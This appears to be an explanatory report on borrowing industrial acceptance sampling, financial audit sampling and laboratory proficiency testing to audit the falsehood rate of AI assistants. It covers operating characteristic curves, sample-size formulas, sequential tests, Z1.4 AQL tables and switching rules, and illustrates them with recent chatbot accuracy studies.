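# Industrial, financial and laboratory sampling rules as models for auditing the truthfulness of AI-generated text

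## What is being audited, and the three practices it could copy

A truthfulness audit is an outside check on an AI system's falsehood rate, the share of its answers that contain a false statement. The auditor checks a sample of answers and draws a conclusion about all of them. Nobody can check every answer a popular assistant gives, since verifying a single one can take a competent person minutes or hours. The audit's worth therefore depends on how the auditor picks the sample and what the auditor may conclude from it.

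Other trades have long had to judge a whole from a small sample. Factories accept or reject a shipment after inspecting a small part of it, financial auditors judge a year of transactions from a few dozen records, and regulators judge medical laboratories by a handful of test specimens. All three follow written rules that practitioners have debated for decades. It is not obvious how many of those rules apply to AI-generated text.

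### Where the idea comes from

The proposal goes back to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which argued that society could hold AI systems to stricter standards of truth than it holds people. The paper distinguished an honest system, which says only what it believes, from a truthful one, which says only what is true. It chose truthfulness as the target, partly because a checker can then compare a statement with the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. That choice also makes an outside audit feasible.

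*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard does not require perfection. A plain falsehood rate is coarser because it counts every false statement, whether or not a better system would have caught it.

Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certification bodies would assess a whole system, mainly before its release, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that somebody had challenged. Evans and colleagues also imagined organisations that would test systems already in use, try to make them produce falsehoods and publish the results, much as consumer-protection bodies test other products.

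Certification needs a number for the whole system, and here the paper comes close to sampling theory. One measure it proposes is the average number of negligent falsehoods over some distribution of inputs, counted per claim, per word, per question answered or per conversation. If a system states a negligent falsehood on 1 input in 1,000, the evaluator needs at least thousands of inputs, which the paper describes as impractical to judge by hand. The inputs must also resemble what real users ask, or a system could be truthful in the test but not afterwards. As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggested searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release, where users consent.

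They also wanted a search for the most severe falsehoods a system can produce. Random sampling is poorly suited to this, because a falsehood that turns up once in a million answers will almost certainly be absent from a sample of several hundred, however harmful it is.

### Audits and calls for audits in 2025 and 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent call for outside auditing. It proposes that independent experts with access to non-public information verify what the leading AI developers claim about safety and security. Its scope is much wider than false statements and includes misuse, model theft and company decision-making. But its examples of harmful failure include false medical information, and a developer's published falsehood rate seems like a claim such an auditor could verify. The paper borrows openly from finance, for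 example by recommending a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, cites the chief executive of Microsoft AI as telling the BBC that there is now broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems. Full Fact has started work without such access. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, scoring them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but recurring faults included outdated figures presented as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere.

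In one larger exercise, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union ran the study with the BBC, and its press release (EBU, 2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major accuracy issues affected 20%, so the 45% figure is not a falsehood rate.

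NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests 11 chatbots each quarter on 10 provably false claims then spreading online. In the January round of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

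Academic work has found better results on some tasks, but the results depend on the form of the test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 on 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. The best systems exceeded 90% accuracy on multiple-choice questions but did 11–13% worse when they had to answer freely, which is how people use them.

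These percentages differ so much because they describe different things. In all of these exercises, the testers chose the questions rather than sampling at random from the answers ordinary users had received. An assistant could err in 36% of its answers about elections but only 1% of its answers overall, if most people ask it for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. NewsGuard's test measures how well a chatbot resists false claims already in circulation, which is useful to know, but the 28% doesn't estimate the error rate across all the chatbot's answers.

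Two further papers come closer to an audit in the sampling sense. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a widely deployed language model that runs on users' own devices. It found that the model confidently made things up when it should have been cautious, and refused when it had no need to. The paper recommends that auditors test the version developers can deploy, not only the one in benchmark results. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a certification test. The tester sets a threshold for the failure rate, another AI model judges the answers, and a statistical procedure that allows for the judge's mistakes determines whether the true rate exceeds the threshold. The result is a verdict with a stated risk of error, a kind that industrial inspectors have used since before the Second World War.

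### Acceptance sampling, financial auditing and proficiency testing

In acceptance sampling, the method used in factories, an inspector working for the buyer or the manufacturer takes a random sample from a batch of goods, counts the faulty pieces and accepts or rejects the whole batch on that count. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that the main purpose is to decide about the batch, not to estimate its quality. A rejected batch may go back to the supplier or be checked piece by piece. Under the main American standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, a supplier with a poor record faces stricter inspection of later batches.

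Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories published their method of sampling inspection in 1929. The US military applied it to bullets during the Second World War. NIST explains that the military needed to sample because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. The military's procedures became MIL-STD-105, a defence standard that many civilian firms also adopted. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1995, but Z1.4 and the international standard ISO 2859 still contain its tables and rules.

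An independent financial auditor may want to rely on one of a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. To test the control, the auditor checks a sample of payments for evidence of approval. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, the auditor decides beforehand what rate of missing approvals would be tolerable. If the sample does not support relying on the control, the auditor reconsiders how much direct testing the amounts in the accounts need, rather than rejecting the records or sending them back. A properly authorised payment may lack a signature, so a control can fail fairly often while the accounts contain fewer errors.

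In laboratory proficiency testing, an outside programme sends each laboratory specimens, such as blood, for which it already holds an assigned value, the answer it treats as correct. The laboratory analyses the specimens and reports its results, and the programme grades them. The programme does not examine the laboratory's ordinary output, and its grade is a judgement of the laboratory's competence, not of any particular patient's result. American federal rules require laboratories that run all but the simplest tests on patients to take part, and one that keeps failing may have to retrain its staff or stop offering the test. Most of the chatbot tests of 2025 and 2026 have this form, with questions in place of specimens, although the usual consequence of a bad score is only publicity.

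### An assistant with a declared rate of 1%

Suppose an assistant gives 2 million answers a month, and its maker declares that 1% of them, or 20,000, contain a false statement. An outside auditor wants to know whether to believe the maker. The auditor has access to a random selection of the answers but only enough staff to check a limited number of them.

That auditor can consult each of the older practices on how many answers to check, what falsehood rate to tolerate, and which set of answers the verdict covers. The second question includes whether the maker's 1% is an average, a ceiling or a promise. On the third, a verdict on the answers given in March covers a finite set that already exists, but users in April care about the process that produces the answers, and the maker may have changed the model in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit conclusion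 misleading within days or weeks.

In industrial inspection, an item is the single thing the inspector draws and judges, such as a bullet, an invoice or, here, an answer. A nonconforming item is one that fails the requirement. Here that means an answer containing a false statement, and an answer with three false statements still counts once. A lot is a defined set of items that the inspector accepts or rejects together based on one sample. Inspectors can define a lot for their own convenience, and the US regulation *7 CFR Part 43* notes that an inspection lot may differ from the lot a factory produced or shipped.

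A sampling plan consists of two numbers, written (n, c). The inspector checks n random items and accepts the lot if at most c, the acceptance number, are nonconforming. Under the plan (60, 0), for example, the auditor checks 60 answers and accepts the maker's answers for that month only if all 60 are free of false statements.

Any plan that checks only a sample can make two kinds of error. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting work that is good enough, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting work that is not. CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, gives 5% and 10%, respectively, as the most common targets. Both risks depend on which quality levels count as good enough and as unacceptable, so neither has a single value until someone sets those two levels.

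### The operating characteristic curve

An operating characteristic (OC) curve brings the two risks into one picture. It plots the probability that a plan accepts against the true rate of nonconforming items, p. The calculation starts from a single draw, in which a randomly chosen answer contains a false statement with probability p and is free of them with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, any particular sequence with d false answers and n − d sound ones has probability p^d (1 − p)^(n − d). The false answers can fall in different places in the sequence, and the number of possible arrangements is C(n, d), the number of ways to choose d things from n. Multiplying the two gives the probability of finding exactly d false answers. The plan accepts when d is anything from 0 to c, so the auditor adds up those cases:

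$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} C(n,d)\, p^d (1-p)^{n-d}$$

This is the binomial formula, which treats p as constant from draw to draw, although p changes slightly as items are removed from a finite lot. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* therefore assumes that the lot is very large compared with the sample. A sample of 60 answers from 2 million easily meets that condition.

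With an acceptance number of zero only the first term of the sum survives, and the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^60 for the plan (60, 0). Three points on its curve, applied to the assistant, are these:

| True falsehood rate | False answers a month | Probability that (60, 0) accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 54.7% |
| 2% | 40,000 | 29.8% |
| 5% | 100,000 | 4.6% |

The plan works well against a rate of 5%, since an assistant that bad would pass fewer than one audit in twenty. This fits an example in the PCAOB's standard, in which an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. The plan does badly at testing the maker's actual claim of 1%. If that claim is exactly right, the auditor still rejects the assistant 45.3% of the time. An assistant with a true rate of 2% passes nearly three audits in ten.

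Raising the acceptance number helps the maker but increases the user's risk. Under the plan (60, 1), which allows one false answer, an assistant with a true error rate of 1% passes about 88% of the time. One with a true error rate of 5% passes about 19% of the time, roughly four times as often as before. With the sample fixed at 60 answers, the auditor can lower one party's risk only by raising the other's.

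## How many answers must be checked

The auditor has to check more answers to lower the maker's risk and the users' risk at the same time. The number of additional answers depends mostly on the falsehood rate the auditor wants to rule out, and hardly at all on how many answers the assistant gave that month.

### Samples with no false answers

Under a plan (n, 0), an assistant with falsehood rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n. Once the auditor has chosen an unacceptable rate p and a consumer's risk β, the sample must be large enough that

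$$(1-p)^n \le \beta$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln β. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. The same risk of 5% gives these sample sizes for lower rates:

| Falsehood rate to rule out | False answers a month at that rate | Checks needed, with none false |
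|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 20 | 299,572 |

"Ruling out" a rate of 5% or more means here that if the true rate were that high, 59 answers would all be sound at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, because that probability would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

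The number of checks depends much more on the error rate to be ruled out than on the accepted risk of ruling it out wrongly. If no errors are found, ruling out a 1% error rate takes 230 checks at a 10% risk and 459 at a 1% risk, so a tenfold cut in the risk only doubles the number. Ruling out a 0.1% error rate at a 10% risk takes about 2,300 checks, ten times as many as for 1%.

Doctors know a shortcut for this formula as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report that a complication has never happened to their patients. After n operations without the complication, for n above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The shortcut works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The formula then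 simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, which gives 60, 300, 3,000 and 300,000 for the four rows of the table.

The 1% row is unsuitable for testing the maker's claim of 1%. An assistant with a rate of exactly 1% fails the plan (299, 0) about 95% of the time, because the plan is designed to reject such assistants. Even an assistant with a rate of 0.1% fails it about one time in four.

### Why 2 million answers need hardly more checks than 20,000

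The number of answers in the lot does not appear in the formula, which treats the lot as very large. A sample that takes in most of a lot leaves little to be uncertain about, and statisticians allow for this with the finite-population correction, which multiplies the standard error of the sample's result by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where N is the size of the lot. For 299 answers out of 20,000 the factor is 0.993, and for 299 out of 2 million it is 0.9999. The exact calculation for a finite lot tells the same story. To rule out a rate of 1%, the auditor needs 277 sound answers from a lot of 2,000, 296 from a lot of 20,000 and 299 from a lot of 2 million. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, who applied acceptance sampling to text labelled by human annotators, likewise found that batches larger than 1,000 change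 the required sample only slightly.

This makes "review 10%" a poor rule. *Statistical Quality Control*, a textbook, describes it as common in industry before modern sampling tables, often with an acceptance number of zero. In the book's example, 4% of the goods are defective. A lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, since the inspector looks at only 5 pieces. A lot of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 less than 2%. A supplier of such goods would therefore have a strong motive to present them in small lots.

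An AI company whose auditor reviewed 10% of its answers would have the same motive to divide them by customer, language or day. Applied to all 2 million answers together, the rule instead requires too many checks. The auditor would have to review 200,000 answers, more than 600 times as many as are needed to rule out a rate of 1%.

### Why the factory tables use lot size anyway

The tables in Z1.4 and ISO 2859 nevertheless prescribe larger samples for larger lots. In an example from ISO's *Sampling procedures* (1995), a guide to the international tables, the sample rises from 80 to 125 when the lot doubles from 900 to 1,800. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2006) has since replaced that guide. Codex Alimentarius (2004), the international body for food standards, states that there is no mathematical relationship between lot size and sample size. The designers of the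 tables deliberately made sample size increase with lot size to reduce the risk of a wrong decision about a large lot.

A Codex example uses a lot of 8,500 items of whole milk. An inspector who checks 5 items and allows no failures has a one-in-ten chance of passing the lot if 36.9% of it, or more than 3,000 items, is nonconforming. An inspector who checks 50 and allows up to 3 failures has the same chance of passing it if 12.9%, or about 1,100 items, is nonconforming. A larger lot would not change either plan's accuracy, but it would increase the harm done by a wrong verdict.

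The 1995 guide gives that as its first reason. The second is cost, because a sample of 80 is a modest expense for a lot of 1,000 but an unreasonable one for a lot of 100. The third is that random selection is harder to do correctly when the sample is a very small part of the lot. This third reason matters little for an AI system's answers, because a computer can number them and draw a random sample whether there are a thousand or a billion.

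The larger samples also protect good suppliers. According to the guide, a lot exactly at the agreed tolerable level passes about 88% of the time when the sample is so small that no failures are allowed, and about 98% of the time when the sample is large enough to allow five.

Tying sample size to lot size is a decision about costs, which an auditor of AI systems can make directly. Codex Alimentarius' *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling* advises choosing a plan by its total cost, above all the cost of wrongly accepting or rejecting a lot, and not just by the cost of testing. The number of answers is only a rough guide to that cost. An assistant that gives 20,000 answers a month to hospital pharmacists may well need a larger sample than one that gives 2 million answers about recipes. Z1.4 also puts every lot above 500,000 in one class, according to the list reproduced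 in the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, so 2 million answers would get the same sample as 600,000.

### Allowing one, two or three false answers

Suppose that a falsehood rate of 5% is unacceptable and a rate of 1% is good. The auditor can hold the risk of passing the bad assistant at 5% while allowing some false answers in the sample, provided the sample grows to compensate:

| False answers allowed | Checks needed | Chance that an assistant at 1% passes |
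|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Allowing one false answer adds 34 checks and cuts the good maker's risk of rejection from 45% to 24%. Allowing a second and then a third adds about 30 checks each time and reduces the risk by less. Allowing a fourth brings the sample to 181 checks and the risk down to 4%. Sample sizes for other error rates grow in much the same proportions. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 checks if no false answers are allowed, 473 if one is allowed, 628 for two and 773 for three.

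Zero-failure plans have a further drawback if the maker checks its own answers before the auditor does. The Codex information document notes that a producer can pass its own inspection and then fail the buyer's identical one by bad luck. The chance of this peaks at 25%, when the plan accepts half the time. A maker with a true failure rate of 1% faces almost that chance under the plan (59, 0).

An auditor who has fixed both risks can search for the smallest plan that keeps within them. *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans* (Kiermeier, 2008) describes software that does this by trial and error, starting from a sample of one and adding items until some acceptance number satisfies both conditions. With the customary risks of 5% for the producer and 10% for the consumer, and the same two rates of 1% and 5%, the smallest plan is 132 checks with up to three false answers allowed.

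### Stopping early

Some of those checks are wasted. If the first 50 answers include six false ones, the verdict is already clear. Double sampling saves part of this work by splitting the sample in two. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single plan, (134, 3), with a double plan that gives almost the same protection:

1. The auditor checks 88 answers. If at most 1 is false, the assistant passes, and if 4 or more are false, it fails.
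2. If 2 or 3 are false, the auditor checks another 88.
3. The assistant passes if the two samples together contain at most 4 false answers, and otherwise fails.

The expected number of checks is 88 plus 88 times the probability that the first sample is inconclusive. At a true rate of 1%, that probability is 20.8%, so the average is about 106 checks. At 5%, it is 29.1%, and the average is about 114. Both averages are below 134, but an audit whose first sample is inconclusive needs 176 checks.

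ISO 28592 (ISO, 2017) provides simpler double sampling plans. The first sample passes if it contains no nonconforming items and fails if it contains two or more. If it contains exactly one, a second sample is taken, which must contain none. ISO 28596 (ISO, 2022), intended for auditors as well as factory inspectors, also provides two-stage plans, which use earlier information about the supplier to reduce the sample size.

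The statistician Abraham Wald carried the idea to its limit with the sequential probability ratio test, in which the auditor decides after every single item whether to stop. The test compares two hypotheses, here a falsehood rate of 1% and one of 5%. After each answer the auditor asks how much more probable the results so far would be under the second hypothesis than under the first. It is convenient to keep the logarithm of that ratio as a running score, starting from zero:

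- A false answer is five times as probable under the 5% hypothesis, so it adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609.
- A sound answer is slightly less probable under it, so it adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041.

The two risks determine where the auditor stops. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, gives the usual approximations for the stopping limits. The assistant passes when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) and fails when it rises to ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the producer's risk and β is the consumer's. If α is 5% and β is 10%, these limits are −2.251 and 2.890.

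The auditor can apply these limits by counting answers, without calculating logarithms. The assistant passes after 55 answers if none is false. Each false answer raises that requirement by 40, to 95 answers with one false and 135 with two. The assistant fails if the second false answer occurs within the first 9 answers, the third within the first 49, or the fourth within the first 90.

| Plan | Most checks possible | Average at a true rate of 1% | Average at a true rate of 5% |
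|---|---|---|---|
| Single (134, 3) | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| Double (88 + 88) | 176 | 106 | 114 |
| Wald's test | no fixed limit | 85 | 71 |

Wald's approximate formulas give lower averages, 81 and 58. They don't account for how far one false answer moves the score, often well past the upper limit, so the averages in the table come from following the test draw by draw.

Sequential sampling saves fewer checks when the true error rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. At a rate of about 2.5%, the score drifts neither up nor down, so audits average roughly 120 checks and some run far beyond 134. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the sample size of the equivalent single plan and using that plan's acceptance number to decide. They found that sequential sampling with this cap needed the fewest checks overall. In data annotation, it took roughly half as many checks as estimating the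 error rate.

All these plans give a pass-or-fail verdict but only a rough estimate of the error rate. An auditor who wants to publish a rate such as "1%, give or take half a percentage point" needs to check about 1,500 answers, more than ten times as many as the single plan above requires. Stopping early makes the estimate even rougher, and the 1995 ISO guide tells inspectors who want to track a producer's average quality to finish every sample.

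### When a check takes half an hour, and when it takes seconds

If a person needs half an hour to verify one answer, 59 answers take about 30 hours and 299 take about 150. The 2,995 answers needed to rule out a rate of 0.1% take almost 1,500 hours, most of a working year, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take some 150,000 hours. Checking takes so long that stopping early is worthwhile. For an assistant with a true rate of 1%, Wald's test saves about 25 hours over the single plan. It also suits a person who checks answers one after another anyway. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that double sampling becomes impractical when each round of results is slow to arrive, as with food tests that take two or three days. A team of fact-checkers working in parallel could have a similar problem, and would do better to decide after each batch than after each answer.

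A model that judges an answer in five seconds would finish 2,995 answers in about four hours, and a hundred copies running in parallel would finish 299,572 in the same time. Those copies could judge all 2 million answers in little more than a day, which would eliminate sampling risk and leave little benefit in using stopping rules. The model would still make mistakes, and a larger sample would not reduce them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sound answers, it would report 20,000 false answers in a month that contained none, the same number the maker declares.

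Sending human checkers only the answers that a fast model flags as suspicious is a sensible way to find errors, but Klie and colleagues caution that such samples can give biased estimates of the error rate. They still regard random sampling as the best tool for measuring quality.

### The conditions on the arithmetic

These calculations apply unchanged to bullets, invoices and paragraphs of generated text, provided that the auditor draws the items independently and at random and judges each one correctly.

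The first condition can hold even when false answers are concentrated in certain topics or on certain days, as long as every answer in the lot has the same chance of selection. The 1995 ISO guide makes the same point about a lot that mixes the output of a good machine and a bad one. The OC curve remains valid for that lot, although the mixture may hide the bad machine. The calculation can go wrong when the auditor draws whole conversations, or counts several claims from one answer as separate draws, because errors within a conversation or an answer tend to occur together. It can also go wrong when the auditor sees only the conversations of users who agreed to share them. If those users ask easier questions than everyone else, 299 sound answers rule out a 1% rate of false answers only for those users.

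If a checker misses one in five false answers, a falsehood rate of 5% will look like 4%. To rule out a rate of 5%, the auditor then needs 74 answers that all pass the check, instead of 59. The auditor can work out this number only after measuring how often the checker misses false answers.

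## The acceptance quality limit in ANSI/ASQ Z1.4

An auditor who designs a sampling plan from scratch has to choose two falsehood rates, one good and one unacceptable, and assign a risk to each. With ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, the auditor chooses only the acceptance quality limit (AQL) and looks up the rest in tables. An accepted lot can have an error rate above the AQL, although the AQL is easily mistaken for a maximum.

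*Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), the edition of Z1.4 still in force, defines the acceptance quality limit (AQL) as the worst process average that is tolerable when a supplier submits a continuing series of lots. The American Society for Quality (ASQ), which publishes the standard, no longer recommends the older name, "acceptable quality level", and says that naming an AQL does not make it a desirable level of quality. The standard covers data and records as well as manufactured goods, so its scope does not exclude a collection of written answers.

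### From lot size to sampling plan

The user first chooses an AQL and an inspection level. NIST explains that the inspection level sets the relationship between lot size and sample size. Level II is the usual choice. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of Z1.4's predecessor MIL-STD-105, allows level I when less discrimination between good and bad lots is enough, and level III when the user needs more. Four special levels give very small samples for use when large risks are tolerable.

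The lot size and inspection level determine a code letter. The letter and the AQL then determine the sample size, the acceptance number and the rejection number. In an ordinary single plan, the rejection number is one higher than the acceptance number. The table below applies these steps to the assistant's 2 million monthly answers and to a smaller lot of 10,000, assuming the auditor uses level II and takes the maker's declared 1% as the AQL.

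| | 2 million answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lot-size class | over 500,000 | 3,201 to 10,000 |
| Code letter | Q | L |
| Answers to check | 1,250 | 200 |
| Accept if false answers number | 21 or fewer | 5 or fewer |
| Reject if false answers number | 22 or more | 6 or more |

*AQL calculation tables*, a help page for quality-control software, has the same letters, sample sizes and acceptance numbers. The sample sizes also agree with a chart from QCADVISOR (2023), which lists 500 for the larger lot at level I and 2,000 at level III. The AQL can change these sizes, because some combinations of letter and AQL have no plan and the user has to take the plan for a different letter.

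At half an hour per answer, checking takes 625 hours under the larger plan and 100 under the smaller one. Adding one answer to a lot of 10,000 moves it into the next class and raises its basic sample from 200 to 315.

### Two plans with the same AQL

The binomial formula gives these points on the two OC curves:

| True falsehood rate | (200, 5) accepts | (1,250, 21) accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
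| 1.5% | 91.8% | 74.6% |
| 2% | 78.7% | 24.5% |
| 3% | 44.3% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 6.2% | almost never |

Both plans rarely reject lots from a supplier at the AQL, as the designers intended. The AQL marks only this point near the top of the curve, and how fast the curve falls beyond it depends mostly on the sample size. Under the smaller plan, a lot with three times the AQL, or 300 false answers in 10,000, passes about 44% of the time. The larger plan almost never passes such a lot, but it still accepts one lot in four when the rate is 2%, which for the assistant means 40,000 false answers a month.

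Accepting a lot does not change its contents. If a maker delivers lot after lot in which 3% of the answers are false, the inspector using the smaller plan will accept some and reject others, depending only on which answers happen to be in the sample. The accepted lots will contain about as many false answers as the rejected ones.

A buyer who wants to know how bad an accepted lot might be needs the limiting quality, which is a poor quality level that the plan has only a small, stated probability of accepting. Both plans have an AQL of 1%, but at a 10% probability of acceptance, the limiting quality is about 4.6% for the smaller plan and about 2.25% for the larger one.

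The gap between the two figures can be much wider when the AQL is strict. The Department of Defense gives 125 as the minimum sample for an AQL of 0.1%, and the plan for that sample allows no nonconforming items. A lot with 1% nonconforming items, ten times the AQL, still passes 28% of the time. The lowest AQL in the tables is 0.01%, and the Department of Defense describes them as unsuitable for quality levels measured in parts per million. They therefore offer no plan for an auditor concerned with a dangerous falsehood that appears once in 100,000 answers.

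Under the military standard, users should choose a plan by its limiting quality when a lot is not part of a series. This applies directly to a one-off audit of an AI system, and ISO warns against using AQL plans in audits at all. A certificate reading "passed at AQL 1%" after one sample of 200 would greatly overstate the protection the sample provides.

### What a narrow pass reveals

An OC curve gives the chance of acceptance for a lot whose falsehood rate is known. After the audit, the buyer knows that the lot passed but still doesn't know its true rate.

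Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) calculated this second kind of risk for plans from ISO 2859-1, the international counterpart of Z1.4. They considered a lot of 1,200 items under normal inspection at level II, with 19 different AQLs. They defined a lot as bad if its share of nonconforming items exceeded the AQL, and calculated the probability that a lot was bad when its sample contained exactly the highest number of nonconforming items the plan allows. This consumer's risk was high for all the plans and close to 1 for some, especially those with small samples and large AQLs. Assuming at the outset that most production is good lowered the risk but did not remove the problem.

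The result is similar for the assistant. Suppose the auditor initially considers every falsehood rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then finds exactly 21 false answers among 1,250. The lot passes, but the probability that the true rate exceeds 1% is about 99%, since the rate in the sample is 1.7%. With 12 false answers, the probability would be about 52%, and with 6, about 3%.

The finding of Göb and colleagues therefore concerns lots that only just pass, and it treats the AQL as a maximum, which the standard does not promise. Their figure near 1 is not the chance that an ordinary accepted lot is bad, because a good supplier seldom comes so close to the limit. Still, the finding is a strong reason to publish the number of false answers along with the verdict, since a pass with 6 false answers is very different evidence from a pass with 21. The paper likewise argues that inspection should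 supply information about quality as well as a verdict.

### How the switching rules work

The protection that a single AQL plan lacks is supposed to come from what happens over a series of lots. According to ASQ, the concept of an AQL applies only when the inspector also uses rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection, and for stopping. Inspection begins at normal. The military standard has these rules:

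| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector rejects 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | 10 lots in a row pass, their samples contain few enough nonconforming items in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | A lot fails or gives a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
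| Tightened to a stop | The inspector has rejected 5 lots in total since tightened inspection began |

Only the first inspection of each lot counts toward the supplier's record, so a supplier cannot improve that record by correcting a rejected lot and resubmitting it. After a stop, inspection resumes only once the supplier has taken corrective action, and at the tightened level.

ISO 2859-1 has almost the same rules. One difference, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, is that a supplier qualifies for reduced inspection when a running score reaches 30. ASQ changed its own stopping rule in 2003, so a contract should state the rule in full rather than just cite "Z1.4".

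Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample size and lowers the acceptance number. *AQL Based Acceptance Sampling Schemes*, a guide to software written for a course at Brigham Young University, gives an example with an AQL of 1.5% and a lot of 3,201 to 10,000 items. The normal plan samples 200 items and accepts the lot if at most 7 are defective, while the tightened plan allows at most 5. A supplier with a true defect rate of 3% passes 75% of the time under the normal plan and 44% under the tightened one.

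Over a long series of lots, switching between the two plans works better than using either alone. With switching, the plans accept 95% of lots when the true rate is 1.9% and 10% when it is 4.6%. According to the guide, a single fixed plan with the same two risks would need 359 checks per lot instead of 200. An auditor who expects to return every month can therefore check fewer answers each time than one who comes only once.

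How soon a poor supplier moves to tightened inspection depends on P, the probability that one lot passes. The first rejection takes 1/(1 − P) lots on average. If any of the next four lots also fails, which has probability 1 − P⁴, the supplier moves to tightened inspection, and otherwise the count starts again. The average number of lots before the switch is then

$$\frac{2-P^4}{(1-P)(1-P^4)}$$

With one lot a month and the plan (1,250, 21), an assistant with a falsehood rate of 2% would move to tightened inspection after 2.7 months on average. At 1.5% it would take almost 10 months, and at exactly 1% it would take more than 3,000. The switching rules distinguish these three assistants much better than a single month's verdict does.

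They are slow, though. Even an assistant that failed every audit would reach the stop only after seven lots, two under normal inspection and five under tightened. That would take seven months, in which it would give 14 million answers. Weekly lots would shorten the wait to seven weeks, but each would fall under letter P, with a sample of 800, so the auditor would have to check about 3,400 answers a month. Daily lots would require 500 checks each, or 15,000 a month. A maker that replaces its model every few weeks might never keep one long enough for the monthly version to work.

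### Pressure on the supplier

According to the abstract in Standards Norway's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, the scheme is meant to motivate the producer through the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". Suppliers whose average quality only matches the AQL can expect an occasional rejection, and tightened inspection makes rejections more frequent. The cheapest way to avoid rejections is to deliver work comfortably better than the AQL.

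In a factory, the pressure on suppliers comes from rejected lots, which they must sort or go unpaid for. Sorting also protects the buyer directly. If the supplier checks every item in each rejected lot and replaces the bad ones, the average share of nonconforming items reaching the buyer cannot exceed a certain limit. For the plan (1,250, 21), that limit is about 1.2%, whatever quality the supplier originally produced, because very bad lots almost always fail and get sorted.

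An assistant's answers reach users within seconds, so by the time an auditor rejects the March lot, people have already read them and perhaps acted on them. Sorting the lot cannot undo that. The 1.2% limit therefore no longer holds, and the scheme can only apply pressure. Text held before release, such as a batch of product descriptions or translated manuals, is an exception, because a publisher could send the batch back as a factory's customer would.

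Someone must also be able to reject a failed lot. Z1.4 leaves the choice of AQL to the contract or to a "responsible authority" that buyer and seller have agreed on. A hospital or bank that buys an assistant for its staff could fill that role, withhold part of the fee after a failed lot and end the contract after a stop. The millions of people who use a free assistant have no such contract. They also rarely learn which of their answers were false, so they can't be expected to leave because 2% are.

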